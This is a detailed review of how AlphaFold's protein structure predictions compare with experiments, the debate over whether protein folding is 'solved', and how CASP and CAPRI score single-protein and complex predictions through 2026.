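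Outsiders could not have replaced these estimates if DeepMind had withheld them. Earlier in 2020, the CASP community had modelled ten coronavirus proteins and rated the models with many different programs. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one rating program had put an AlphaFold model first, and for only one target. So Curry was wrong that nobody could tell the good predictions from the bad, but his claim was nearly true of anyone who lacked AlphaFold's own estimates.

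AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Users treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores from 70 to 90 as moderate to high. These scores are useful only if errors are small where confidence is high, and testing that requires a large set of new experimental structures.

### Testing predictions against the raw data

Terwilliger and colleagues ran such a test in the study described earlier. Their 215 crystal structures had entered the public archive between December 2021 and May 2022, after AlphaFold2's release, so the program could not have learned from them. They redetermined each structure automatically from its X-ray data, starting from an AlphaFold prediction. The 102 density maps they used as the standard came from the cases with the best results.

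AlphaFold's predictions had helped to produce those maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published structures still fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, which counts against the suggestion that disagreements between them mostly reflect errors in the published structures.

Part of the gap came from a gentle warping of the whole molecule. The predicted distance between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart was usually right to within about 0.1 Å, but for atoms around 50 Å apart the discrepancy grew to 0.7 Å. Between two crystal structures of the same protein, it grew only to 0.4 Å. The researchers then bent each prediction smoothly towards the published structure, which removed the warping but kept local differences. The average correlation with the maps rose from 0.56 to 0.67, still well below the published structures' 0.86, and the median RMSD fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. The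 same treatment also lowered the median RMSD between pairs of crystal structures to 0.4 Å. Over short distances, then, AlphaFold's backbone was typically about as close to the published structure as a second crystal structure would be.

The side chains were less accurate. To test them separately, the researchers attached each predicted side chain to the published backbone and checked whether it fitted the density. They left out amino acids with low confidence and those close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, so crystal packing cannot explain the results. About 20% of the predicted side chains differed from the published ones by at least 1.5 Å, and about a third of these (7% of the total) clearly did not fit the data. Between pairs of crystal structures, 6% of side chains differed by that much, and 2% of the total clearly did not fit. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that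 biologists cared about most. Of the 733 that the original papers mentioned by name, 53 (again 7%) had predicted side chains that did not fit the data.

The predictions also looked better than they were. They fitted the data worse than the published structures did, but their backbone and side-chain geometry was slightly more typical of proteins in general.

The errors rose steadily as confidence fell:

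| Alpha carbons compared with a crystal structure | Median difference | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Second crystal structure of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores therefore answer much of Curry's complaint about reliability, because a user can see which parts of a model are likely to be wrong. But even in the highest band, one in ten alpha carbons was off by more than 2 Å. The typical error and the share of large errors in that band were both twice as high as those between two experiments. A position with a very high score is probably right, but someone designing a drug around a few particular atoms would still want to check them. Berkeley Lab's article about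 the study likewise says that for this kind of work there is "no substitute for experimental data".

This design tests whether predictions are equivalent to experiments more directly than a contest score can. The density maps show whether the prediction or the published structure is wrong, and the pairs of crystals show how much disagreement is normal. The predictions did not do as well as the second crystal structure, which suggests they are not equivalent to experiments.

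The published structures were bound to have an advantage over a prediction, because experimenters had fitted them to the same X-ray data that produced the maps. The side-chain test is fairer, because nobody had fitted the second crystal structure to the map either. However, the two sets of proteins still differ in difficulty, which probably makes the predictions look somewhat worse. But the sample also favoured AlphaFold, because about 86% of the amino acids in it had confidence scores above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

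The researchers also did not set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They found that the predictions were less accurate than a repeated experiment, but whether the difference matters depends on what the predictions are used for.

The answer also depends on the kind of experiment the predictions are compared with. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by three Google DeepMind employees, describes a study in which Fowler and Williamson compared AlphaFold's models with NMR structures for 904 human proteins. AlphaFold's model was significantly better in 30% of cases and the NMR structure in 2%, according to a score based on the NMR data. A prediction can therefore be less accurate than a good crystal structure and still describe a protein in solution better than a published NMR structure does.

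### Complexes, bound molecules and movement

Other critics accepted that AlphaFold2 did well on single proteins but thought this was too small a part of the problem. Curry pointed out that it could not yet reliably predict the structures of proteins that belong to larger complexes, which include some of the most interesting machinery in the cell. Helliwell noted that a third of all proteins contain metals, and that predicting which metal binds and where was still unsolved. He also stressed, as did Moore and colleagues, that many proteins work by switching between shapes.

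The organisers had limited their claim to "single, ordered, proteins", so these objections apply more to the headlines than to the claim. The restriction excludes a lot. In human proteins, 42% of amino acids have confidence scores below 70. Many of them probably lie in stretches with no fixed shape, which experiments often cannot reveal either.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that AlphaFold2 accurately modelled the parts of three CASP14 targets that hold zinc or haem, an iron-containing group, although its calculations did not include either. For a biologist who wants to know the shape of the site, this is a success. Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano are less favourable in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025), citing haemoglobin, whose structure depends heavily on the association of its four chains and on the haem. AlphaFold nevertheless gives each chain, modelled alone and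 without haem, the same shape as in the complete molecule. They argue that many of the structures in AlphaFold's public database would be unstable if the chain were alone. AlQuraishi had similarly written in 2020 that it was more accurate to think of AlphaFold2 as predicting crystal structures than as predicting a protein's lowest-energy state.

There was less evidence about movement. AlphaFold2 sometimes produced several shapes for a flexible region, and in one CASP14 target it reproduced the flexibility between two domains. The organisers had too little experimental data to assess this properly. Researchers later found that they could often make the program produce alternative shapes by giving it fewer related sequences, but *AlphaFold two years on* still listed "predicting all functional states of a protein" among the limitations in 2024, along with the effects of mutations and the binding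 of other molecules.

AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" largely by replying to objections of this kind. He thought AlphaFold2 could predict the structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given the protein's sequence and those of its relatives. He then distinguished engineering problems, where experts know what has to be done even if the work is long and expensive, from scientific problems, where nobody knows how to reach a solution or how long it will take.

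He used his own forecasts to show that structure prediction had been a scientific problem. In 2018, he expected a median error of 4 Å by 2022, but AlphaFold2 reached 1.6 Å by 2020. Now that a route existed, he regarded complexes, bound molecules and unusual amino acids as engineering problems. He was less sure about proteins with several major shapes. He argued that if people insisted on solving every special case first, they could never call a problem like this "solved".

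AlQuraishi's use of "solved" is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the organisers made. A problem can be solved in his sense even if predictions are off by 3 or 4 Å, which is far less accurate than experiment. He also forecast that the special cases would need no further scientific breakthrough. Later blind tests on complexes and drug-like molecules provided evidence about this forecast that nobody had in 2020.

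### Predicting a structure and explaining folding

Even perfect predictions would not have satisfied some critics. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that some people would call the problem solved once any method could predict structures accurately from sequences, but they held out for predictions made "from first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry". Chen and colleagues quoted this passage and agreed. They compared AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. The program learns patterns from proteins that have already folded, so it can bypass the folding process. Chen and colleagues likened the state of the field to astronomy after Kepler found regularities in the planets' motions but before Newton explained them.

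Satisfying one group of critics might not satisfy the other. A simulation that followed every atom could predict structures from physics, as Moore and colleagues wanted, but still be too complicated to provide the compact explanation that Chen and colleagues wanted.

The CASP organisers had already answered earlier versions of these objections. One was that AlphaFold2 uses the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein does not need in order to fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that this dependence was disappearing. In the 2016 and 2018 rounds, the best models of the hardest targets were less accurate when few related sequences were available, but in 2020 they were not. DeepMind's much larger test found that accuracy fell with fewer than about 30 sequences, although some models were accurate with only one. AlphaFold2 can therefore often manage with little evolutionary information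 about a particular protein, but its predictions still depend on other proteins because it learned from the thousands of structures in the archive.

The organisers also replied to critics who wanted a solution to include the folding process. This demand goes back to an argument by Cyrus Levinthal in the late 1960s. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 has two adjustable backbone angles, and each angle can take three values, the chain has 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 10⁹⁵. Even if it tried a new shape every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, it would need more than 10⁷² years to try them all. Real proteins fold quickly, so Levinthal concluded that they must follow specific pathways.

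Kryshtafovych and colleagues called this argument fallacious. A protein's free energy falls as it folds, which steers it towards the final shape without a search through all the alternatives. Interactions between neighbouring amino acids rule out many shapes from the start. The researchers also pointed to the many artificial proteins that fold successfully although their designers never specified a pathway. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a sequence must contain special instructions for the route, but it only explains why folding can be fast in general. A biologist would still have to find out how a particular protein folds.

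The organisers also acknowledged the concern that nobody knew what the network was doing. They argued that it had to be doing more than matching patterns, because the archive contains only a tiny fraction of the atomic arrangements possible at this level of accuracy. They did not claim that it had learned the forces between atoms in the ordinary sense.

In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Outeiral, Nissley and Deane tested how much physics such programs capture. They compared the pathways generated by eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold2, with experimental data on how proteins fold. They report that the pathways contained some information about real folding but predicted it less well than a trivial classifier that used features such as chain length and ignored the sequence.

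Balasco and colleagues tested AlphaFold in a different way, using a small protein called Gbeta1. Earlier experiments had identified single mutations that destabilise this protein so badly that researchers could not produce and study the mutated form. Balasco and colleagues put up to eight of these mutations into the sequence at once, and AlphaFold still predicted the normal fold.

*AlphaFold two years on* describes a result that points the other way. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein but no related sequences. Its confidence scores closely tracked the accuracy of the resulting predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, and ranked them better than an established energy function did. They concluded that the network had learned something like an energy function. This is compatible with the result for Gbeta1, because a program could identify which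 folded shape best suits a sequence without being able to predict whether the chain would stay folded at all after a destabilising mutation.

### Which objections evidence could settle

Measurements can settle the objections about precision and reliability, and for single proteins they largely have. By 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues had shown that AlphaFold's predictions were usually less accurate than a repeat crystal structure of the same protein, which supports Curry and Helliwell on precision. They had also shown that its confidence scores were informative, which weakens Curry's complaint about reliability. Measurements can also settle the objections about scope, but complexes, bound molecules and movement each need their own test, because success with one kind of target is weak evidence about the others.

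The argument over first principles is mainly about which problem scientists had set themselves, and both sides can cite history in their support. In 1973, Christian Anfinsen, who had shown that a protein's sequence contains the information it needs to fold, looked forward to "the a priori prediction of protein conformation". That sounds closer to what Moore and colleagues wanted. But CASP asked groups to compute structures without ever requiring them to work from physics. Balasco and colleagues follow an account that divides the folding problem into three questions: which forces favour the final shape, how the chain reaches it so quickly, and how to predict it from the sequence. They think AlphaFold is close to answering only the last.

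Even AlphaFold2's supporters did not claim that it had explained the folding process. AlQuraishi called that "a completely different problem" and thought it might take five years or a hundred. He added that it had hardly any experimental data for testing an answer and no clear measure of success, so nobody could have judged it with a contest like CASP. He partly wished that he, DeepMind and the organisers had never used the word "solution", because it had raised tempers without advancing the discussion. Much of the quarrel, though, came from the phrase "the classical protein folding problem". If the organisers had written "structure prediction" instead, Chen and colleagues would have had little to object to, but the organisers would still have had to answer Curry and Helliwell.

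## CASP after 2020: saturated scores and harder targets

CASP kept single proteins in the contest after 2020, partly to check its own claim. In their overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that they wanted to know whether predictions were as close to experiment as possible, and where they still fell short. In 2020, the best GDT_TS for the median evaluation unit was already above 90. The best scores rose slightly in 2022 (CASP15) and barely moved in 2024 (CASP16), even though Google DeepMind released AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, during that round.

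The organisers concluded that most single-protein scores had saturated, because predictions now agreed with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. They wrote that the lack of progress was "not because of method deficiencies". If they are wrong and the methods have stalled, people are using predicted structures with errors that further work could remove.

### Why the scores stopped rising

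The organisers' main evidence that scores have reached a ceiling is that the remaining gains came from fixing bad models. In 2024 there were fewer poor scores than before, but the best scores did not change. Programs compared on the same targets also differed mainly in their failures. ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2, had the same median score as the AlphaFold3 server but a lower average, because it failed badly on a few proteins. It scored more than 10 points lower than AlphaFold3 on seven units, three of them viral. The best single entrant, Yang-Server, had a similar median and fewer failures than either. A ceiling would produce this pattern, because if a typical prediction already matches the reference as well as anything could, a better program can improve only on the failures.

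A stall could also produce it. Yang-Server's developers put most of their effort into collecting better sets of related sequences. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' report on single proteins, found that AlphaFold3's advantage lay particularly in estimating its own confidence and selecting among models. Better sequence sets can help the network predict a protein it would otherwise get wrong, and better selection stops a group from submitting a bad model when it has a good one, but neither does much to improve a model that has only small faults.

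Another problem is that nearly all the successful groups used some version of AlphaFold. If several unrelated methods had stopped at the same score, errors in the reference structures would be the most likely reason, but programs built around the same network may share its mistakes.

GDT_TS ignores errors smaller than 1 Å, so it could miss small improvements. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also counted how many targets had a model within various RMSD limits, and again found little change. RMSD does register small errors, so this result makes it more likely that accuracy really had levelled off, but it does not explain why.

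CASP's organisers have mistaken a plateau for a limit before. They set the approximate ceiling at a score of 90 because the trend lines of earlier rounds stopped there, but AlphaFold2 then exceeded 90 on many targets. Contact prediction had a plateau too, with no improvement for 14 years until better methods raised the scores.

The organisers could test this more directly by scoring a second experimental structure of each protein as if it were a prediction, to see whether it beat the best model. The closest existing evidence is Terwilliger and colleagues' comparison of AlphaFold2 with pairs of crystal structures. Even in AlphaFold2's highest-confidence regions, 10% of alpha carbons were more than 2 Å out, compared with 5% between paired crystal structures. Closing that gap would raise the 2 Å part of GDT_TS from 90 to 95, but the total score by only 1.25 points, plus any gains at the other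 three distance cutoffs. Such a small gain could easily go unnoticed between rounds that use different proteins.

CASP scores have therefore probably saturated for most single proteins, meaning they can no longer measure much improvement. The organisers' stronger claim, that deficient methods are not the reason, needs evidence from repeated measurements.

### Large proteins

A ceiling near the top of the scale cannot explain the low scores. On 21 of CASP16's 54 evaluation units, no group reached 90. At least one group did on the other 33 (61%), whereas AlphaFold2 alone exceeded 90 on about two-thirds of the units in 2020. With so few targets, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the share of units above the organisers' threshold clearly had not grown much in four years.

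Of the 21 low-scoring units, 18 came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long. One of the other three had an NMR structure as its reference, and predictions usually agree less well with NMR structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that size is probably the biggest factor reducing accuracy. They do not say how many large proteins scored above 90, so it is hard to tell how much size raises the risk of a low score.

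A target's large size could lower a score without any fault in the prediction. Experimenters often use cryo-EM for large molecules, and a coarse map leaves more room for error in the reference structure. In CASP16, the cryo-EM assessor compared predictions and published structures with the experimental maps and suggested possible improvements to three of the published structures. GDT_TS also tends to be lower for large proteins, because it allows the same error in angstroms whatever the size of the molecule, and a slight bend in a long protein moves its ends a long way.

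The predictions probably account for some of the lost points too, because Terwilliger and colleagues found more long-range warping in the predictions than between two crystal structures of the same protein. A repeated experiment on a large protein would therefore also lose some points, but probably fewer than a prediction would.

### Folds "nearly solved"

The low-scoring models in CASP16 still had roughly the right shape. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, at least one group found the correct fold for every evaluation unit, and predicting the fold of a single domain is "nearly solved". The assessors describe progress since 2022 as "very subtle".

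This verdict is better supported than the organisers' claim about the experimental limit, because its standard is much lower. A model with a GDT_TS of about 50 usually has the right fold, and errors of a few angstroms in the reference structure would rarely change whether the fold is judged to be right. CASP's best models already had the right fold for most targets in 2018. By 2024 they had it for all 54 units, although a larger and more varied set of proteins might still include some that they would get wrong.

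Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) go further in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, where they see "barely any space for further improvements at the backbone level". Their view fits the scores for most targets, but not the 21 units that scored below 90, unless nearly all of those have poor reference structures.

The assessors also report that programs still have trouble with irregular stretches of backbone and with truncated sequences, which arise when an experimenter studies only a piece of a protein. Programs also miss changes in shape caused by a neighbouring chain. Some groups gained accuracy by choosing more carefully which part of the full sequence to model, but in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Arne Elofsson's group reports that its manual adjustments did not significantly improve on AlphaFold3's default server models.

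Most groups were still poor at ranking their own models. CASP's headline scores take the best model that any group submitted for each target, but somebody who needs a structure has to choose a model without knowing the answer. The headline scores are therefore better than any user could expect, though the difference need not be large, since Yang-Server's scores were only slightly below the best overall.

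### The categories CASP dropped

CASP ended three categories before the 2022 round: contact prediction, refinement, and the estimation of single-protein models' accuracy by outside programs. Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues (2023), in *New prediction categories in CASP15*, explain that this followed advances in modelling single proteins. The organisers added categories for RNA structures, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, the accuracy of models of complexes, and sets of alternative shapes. The results from 2020 show that groups had not mastered the old categories when CASP ended them.

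Contact prediction had been a step towards predicting a structure. Its accuracy stayed at about 70% between 2018 and 2020, and by then many groups were predicting the distances between amino acids instead of just whether they were in contact. AlphaFold2 produced coordinates directly, so a separate list of contacts was no longer necessary, although nobody could yet predict one perfectly.

Refinement, in which groups try to improve a rough model, had gone worse. CASP introduced the category in 2008 because its organisers believed that programs that learn from known structures could never reach atomic accuracy without some simulation of physical forces. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that this now looks wrong. Only four refinement methods improved the models on average, and none improved many more than half of its targets. No refined model came close to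 what AlphaFold2 had produced directly. The organisers suggest that modelling programs were already making the easy improvements, and that energy barriers stopped the refinement methods from reaching the right structure.

#### Picking the best model

The accuracy-estimation category tested methods for rating other people's models when no experimental structure is available. More than 70 methods took part in 2020, and the results looked useful. CASP judged the methods mainly by how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a method's top-rated model instead of the best one available. The average loss for the leading methods was about 10 GDT_TS points.

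The programs did much worse in CASP's coronavirus exercise of spring 2020, which covered ten proteins. *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment* reports that 47 groups submitted more than 3,000 models and 700 sets of accuracy estimates. The rating programs gave such different results for which models were best that one group had to devise a way to combine the results.

AlphaFold's models of ORF3a and ORF8, the two proteins whose structures experimenters later solved, had GDT_TS scores of 63 or higher, but almost all the rating programs had ranked other groups' models above them.

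Many rating programs score a model by how closely it agrees with the others, on the assumption that independent mistakes will differ. Suppose nine groups submit similar models that would each score 45, and a tenth submits a very different one that would score 85. Such a program will rank the best model last, and a user who picks its top-ranked model will lose 40 points. Without the tenth model, the loss would be close to zero, so the usual measure of loss depends heavily on which models are in the set. Other programs rate each model by itself, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that unusual features of AlphaFold's models caused errors in those ratings.

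CASP's regular test of the rating programs could not have exposed this problem in 2020, because it used only models from automatic servers and AlphaFold2 did not enter as one. Two proteins are far too few to estimate how often the programs fail, but they show that the test left out the most important case. The organisers acknowledged that their evaluation was misleading in some way.

AlphaFold2's error estimates had been much more reliable, and CASP now describes the estimates that model builders supply as consistently dependable. For single proteins, these estimates largely removed the need for outside programs. In 2024 the model quality assessment category covered complexes, and *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16* (2026) describes a new task of finding the best five among thousands of models. The MassiveFold group generated about 8,000 models for many of the round's targets.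 Access to these models generally did not make participants' predictions more accurate, although some of the weaker groups benefited.

### Choosing targets that AlphaFold3 gets wrong

For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers changed which proteins they looked for. Single proteins no longer have their own general category and appear under "Difficult Protein Structures and Complexes". In its call for targets, CASP tells experimenters that a protein is "likely not a CASP-grade challenge" if AlphaFold3 can produce a high-quality model of it. Suitable targets have become harder to find as a result. Midway through the season, CASP (2026) counted 31 protein targets, including complexes, and 35 RNA targets.

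The policy makes sense for a contest meant to encourage better methods, since a target that every group predicts well cannot be used to rank the groups. It also lowers the average score for reasons unrelated to the quality of the methods.

Suppose program A scores 95 on 80 proteins out of 100 and 65 on the other 20, for an average of 89. The organisers then build the next round entirely from the 20 failures. A's average falls to 65, although the program has not changed. The table also includes a new version of A that repairs half of the failures, and program B, which is as good as A overall but fails on an unrelated set of 20 proteins. On average, only four of B's failures will be among A's.

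| Program | Average on all 100 proteins | Average on A's 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 65 |
| New version of A | 92 | 80 |
| B | 89 | 89 |

The score of the best version of A would drop from 89 to 80 between the two rounds, although it had improved by three points on proteins in general. The selection also makes B look 24 points better than A, although they are equally good. If some of A's failures were bad luck in a single run, A would score above 65 when the contest ran it again and would seem to have improved.

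The difficulty scale behind CASP's old trend lines was based only on each target's similarity to known structures, not on any one program's performance. After AlphaFold2, that similarity made little difference to accuracy, and the organisers wrote that their old difficulty classes were "no longer very relevant".

Running an old program on the new targets shows how hard they are for a method that has not changed, as CASP16 did with AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3. In CASP17, however, AlphaFold3 is a poor baseline for measuring progress because the organisers sought out targets it failed on, and AlphaFold2 probably fails on many of them too. Running old and new programs on a random sample of newly solved structures would measure progress more fairly.

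The organisers also asked for kinds of protein that they consider weak points for prediction, though their own data support some of these choices better than others. They asked for proteins and complexes of more than 1,000 amino acids, and predictions for large proteins did score low in 2024. Predictions for viral proteins, another request, were only slightly less accurate than others overall, but they included some of the very lowest scores. The organisers also wanted proteins with few known relatives. The number of related sequences made little difference to accuracy in 2024, but the round had very few proteins of this kind, so it hardly tested them.

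CASP's call for targets lists membrane proteins, which sit in cell membranes, among the "critical weaknesses" of current methods, but gives no figures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions for them were "indistinguishable" in accuracy from those for soluble proteins, but they had only 15 units from three rounds. If about 40% of all units fall short of 90, chance alone could easily produce anything from three to nine such units among 15. A substantial difference could therefore go undetected in a sample this small, though the data do not show one.

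The organisers scheduled the release of CASP17's scores for 29 November 2026, the day before the conference in Rome began. 毛 and 杨 report that a joint team from Nankai University and the Tianjin supercomputing centre came first in both single-protein rankings they mention, one for a combined score and one for the accuracy of the overall structure. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and then selects from their models, a step at which most groups had been weak in 2024. The information came from the supercomputing centre itself, and the article gives rankings but no scores. The team could have come first with an average score of 70 or of 95, so the rankings don't show how accurate its models were.

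## CAPRI: quality classes for protein complexes

Many proteins work while attached to other proteins, so biologists often need to know how they fit together as well as the shape of each. CAPRI's assessors sort every predicted complex into one of four classes: incorrect, acceptable, medium or high. After CASP's 2024 round, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* still described predicting complexes as "an unsolved challenge", although CAPRI's organisers could have declared success once enough models reached the high class.

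### Predicting how proteins fit together

In docking, the traditional approach, a program takes the separate structures of two proteins, tries many ways of placing one against the other, and uses estimated energy to choose the most stable arrangement. CAPRI's *The experiment and its rules* allows the organisers to supply one partner in its "bound" form, taken from the measured complex. This makes the task easier because proteins often change shape when they bind, and the bound form already has any such change.

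Since 2014, CAPRI has also held joint rounds with CASP, in which groups usually receive only the proteins' sequences and the number of copies of each chain. They have to predict the shape of each protein and how the proteins fit together, and they can get the shapes right but the arrangement wrong. One target in 2020 was an antibody attached to a protein from the virus that causes chickenpox. The public archive held good templates for both partners, but every model put the antibody in the wrong place. In 2022, AlphaFold predicted a single chain of a bacterial protein to within 0.8 Å, apart from the segment at one end. In the real complex, two copies of the chain swap parts. None of the 63 groups produced an acceptable model of the pair, and the best model recovered less than 1% of the true contacts.

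### The three measures and the four classes

The assessors call one partner, usually the larger, the receptor and the other the ligand. *Prediction of protein assemblies, the next frontier* (Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues, 2021) describes the three numbers that determine a model's class.

The first, fnat, is the share of true contacts that the model recovers. Two amino acids on different proteins are in contact if they come within 5 Å of each other. If the measured complex has 50 such pairs and the model contains 26 of them, fnat is 0.52.

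The second, L-rms, measures how far the ligand is from its position in the experimental structure. A program aligns the model's receptor with the experimental one, then calculates the RMSD of the ligand's backbone.

The third, i-rms, covers only the interface, the amino acids within 10 Å of the other protein. The program superimposes these and calculates the RMSD of their backbone atoms. L-rms and i-rms can differ a lot because a small tilt at the interface moves the far end of the ligand much further than the interface atoms. A tilt of 3 degrees shifts an atom 40 Å away by about 2 Å.

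A model belongs to the highest class for which it recovers enough contacts and meets at least one of the two distance limits:

| Class | fnat | L-rms | i-rms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | at least 0.5 | 1 Å or less | or 1 Å or less |
| Medium | at least 0.3 | 5 Å or less | or 2 Å or less |
| Acceptable | at least 0.1 | 10 Å or less | or 4 Å or less |
| Incorrect | below 0.1, whatever the distances | above 10 Å | and above 4 Å |

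The official conditions for the quality classes overlap. A model with an fnat of 0.6, an L-rms of 7 Å and an i-rms of 3 Å meets the conditions for both acceptable and medium. *Transmembrane Protein Docking with JabberDock* explains that assessors check the classes in order, starting with incorrect, and assign the first one that fits, so this model is rated acceptable. They also disqualify models in which the two proteins collide, meaning that too many of their atoms come within 3 Å of each other.

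A model with an fnat of 0.52, an L-rms of 3.0 Å and an i-rms of 1.05 Å is classed as medium. It recovers enough contacts for the high class but exceeds both distance limits. Its i-rms is over the limit by only 0.05 Å, a thirtieth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. With an i-rms of 1.00 Å, the model would be classed as high, even though its L-rms would still be three times the limit.

Daisuke Kihara's group predicted a tail fibre protein from a virus that infects bacteria, and the assessors classed the 2022 model as high. It only just qualified, with an fnat of 0.54, an L-rms of 2.46 Å and an i-rms of 0.99 Å. Almost half of the true contacts were missing, 37% of the contacts in the model were false, and the side chains at the interface were off by about 2 Å. The classes take no account of false contacts or side chains, although the organisers said in 2022 that they might add a condition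 on false contacts.

### Where the limits came from

For the two distance measures, Basu and Wallner (2016), in *DockQ*, cite *Assessment of blind predictions of protein-protein interactions* (2003), a report on seven early CAPRI targets. For the cut-offs, which they call "ad-hoc", they cite a 2007 CAPRI report. The organisers describe the criteria more favourably. In *Joint CASP15-CAPRI54 assembly prediction round of 2022*, their slides for that round, Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues say the criteria were "established as community consensus" and let people understand a model's quality intuitively. Neither account ties the top class to experimental error.

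The 1 Å limit on i-rms is at least plausible. Terwilliger and colleagues found a median difference of 0.6 Å between crystal structures of the same protein. One target in 2020 was the shell of a duck virus, in which the same protein takes up four slightly different positions. Lensink, Nadzirin and colleagues report in *Joint CASP14-CAPRI50 assembly prediction round of 2020* that the backbones of these four copies differed by 0.44 to 0.74 Å. Both comparisons involve whole chains instead of interfaces, and some of the variation in the shell is probably real rather than measurement error. Still, they suggest that an i-rms of 1 Å is not much larger than the difference between repeated measurements.

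The limit on contacts is much harder to reconcile with experimental accuracy, because a high-quality model needs to reproduce only half of them. An experimenter who measured a complex again and found only half of the original contacts would suspect a mistake. A high-quality model is therefore good by the field's standards, but it can be clearly worse than an experiment.

### DockQ and the narrow miss

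Basu and Wallner wanted to avoid treating nearly identical models differently because they fell on opposite sides of a boundary. Their score, DockQ, combines the three measures into one number between 0 and 1:

DockQ = [fnat + 1/(1 + (L-rms/8.5)²) + 1/(1 + (i-rms/1.5)²)] / 3

The model that narrowly missed the top class has an L-rms term of 0.889 and an i-rms term of 0.671. Its score is (0.52 + 0.889 + 0.671)/3, or about 0.69. Reducing the i-rms to 1.00 Å would move the model up a class but raise its score by less than 0.01, to 0.70.

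DockQ has no firmer basis in experiment than the classes do, because Basu and Wallner chose its constants, 8.5 and 1.5, to best reproduce CAPRI's classes in a collection of 56,015 models. On DockQ's scale, the classes begin at 0.23 for acceptable, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high. On 15,328 other models, when the cut-off was low enough to catch 90% of the high-quality ones, 91% of the models above it were high-quality. Most of the disagreements were borderline cases. But the example at 0.69 and Kihara's model, at about 0.72, both fall well short of DockQ's boundary for high.

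Combining the measures also hides what is wrong with a model. For another target in 2022, the standard version of AlphaFold2-Multimer, which DeepMind built for complexes, recovered 78% of the true contacts, with an L-rms of 3.9 Å and an i-rms of 1.9 Å. These values give a DockQ of about 0.67, almost the same as the example's 0.69, although the AlphaFold model has many more of the contacts and the example has a more accurate backbone at the interface. A researcher choosing which amino acids to mutate might prefer the AlphaFold model, but couldn't tell from DockQ alone that it has more of the contacts.

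The same gain in DockQ can also represent different degrees of improvement. *Improving peptide-protein docking with AlphaFold-Multimer using forced sampling* explains that moving a completely misplaced peptide, a short protein chain, to roughly the right site can raise the score from 0.1 to 0.2. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 may take adjustments smaller than an angstrom. An average rise of 0.1 could therefore come from fixing bad models or refining good ones.

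A DockQ score of 1 would be an unrealistic target. *Assessment of scoring functions for computational models of protein-protein interfaces*, which uses DockQ as its ground truth, notes that a score of 1 means a model identical to the crystal structure. In a hypothetical example, a second experiment on the same complex that recovered 90% of the contacts, with an L-rms of 1 Å and an i-rms of 0.6 Å, would score about 0.92.

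### The jump between 2020 and 2022

To rank the groups, CAPRI takes the best of each group's five models for a target and gives one point if it is acceptable, two if it is medium and three if it is high:

Score = N(acceptable) + 2 × N(medium) + 3 × N(high)

The 2020 round had 12 targets, which the organisers scored as 16 parts. Each part earned one point for an acceptable model, two for a medium one and three for a high-quality one, so a perfect score was 48. Three groups tied for first place with 13 points. Chaok Seok's group had five acceptable and four medium results, while the other two each had four acceptable, three medium and one high. These weights are another convention and have no biological basis.

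These scores were low even though the organisers had chosen targets they considered tractable, leaving out those for which they could find no template for any component. DeepMind did not predict complexes that year, but its single-protein models were very good for some of the same targets. For two of them, AlphaFold2 placed 93% and 96% of one chain's alpha carbons within 1 Å of their measured positions. Lensink and colleagues thought starting from models like these would be a "game changer" for docking.

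They were largely right about the size of the change. At the 2022 meeting, they presented AlphaFold2-Multimer's results on the 2020 targets. It produced acceptable or better models for nine parts, the same number as Seok's group, but four were high quality and one was medium, which gives it 18 points to the group's 13. The comparison was made after the round, so it was not a blind test. But it used the same targets, so easier targets cannot explain the gain.

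The 2022 round was the largest so far. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports 37 targets and 21,941 evaluated models. The assessors divided the targets into 38 units. The best first choice from any group was of high quality for 21 units, medium for 11, acceptable for one, and below acceptable for five. The two most consistent groups each produced acceptable or better models for 29 units (76%) when all five of their attempts counted. The comparable figure for Seok's group in 2020 was nine out of 16 (56%). The targets were different, so the two percentages give only a rough idea of the improvement.

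The organisers concluded that AlphaFold2 routinely gave medium-quality models for most targets and that many groups improved on it. The size of the improvement depended on the scoring method. Česlovas Venclovas's group came first both by CAPRI's classes and by total DockQ. A third method counted only how far each DockQ score was above the average for that target, which rewards success where others fail. It ranked Björn Wallner's group first and standard AlphaFold2-Multimer 43rd, while the other two methods ranked AlphaFold2-Multimer in the top 24.

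Groups also had trouble recognising their own best models. For a tobacco protein in the 2022 round, 14 of the 72 groups had a high-quality model among their five, but only three had put it first. CAPRI runs a separate contest in which groups try to pick good models from a shuffled, anonymous set. In 2020 Venclovas's group produced the only medium-quality model for one target but failed to find it in the shuffled set.

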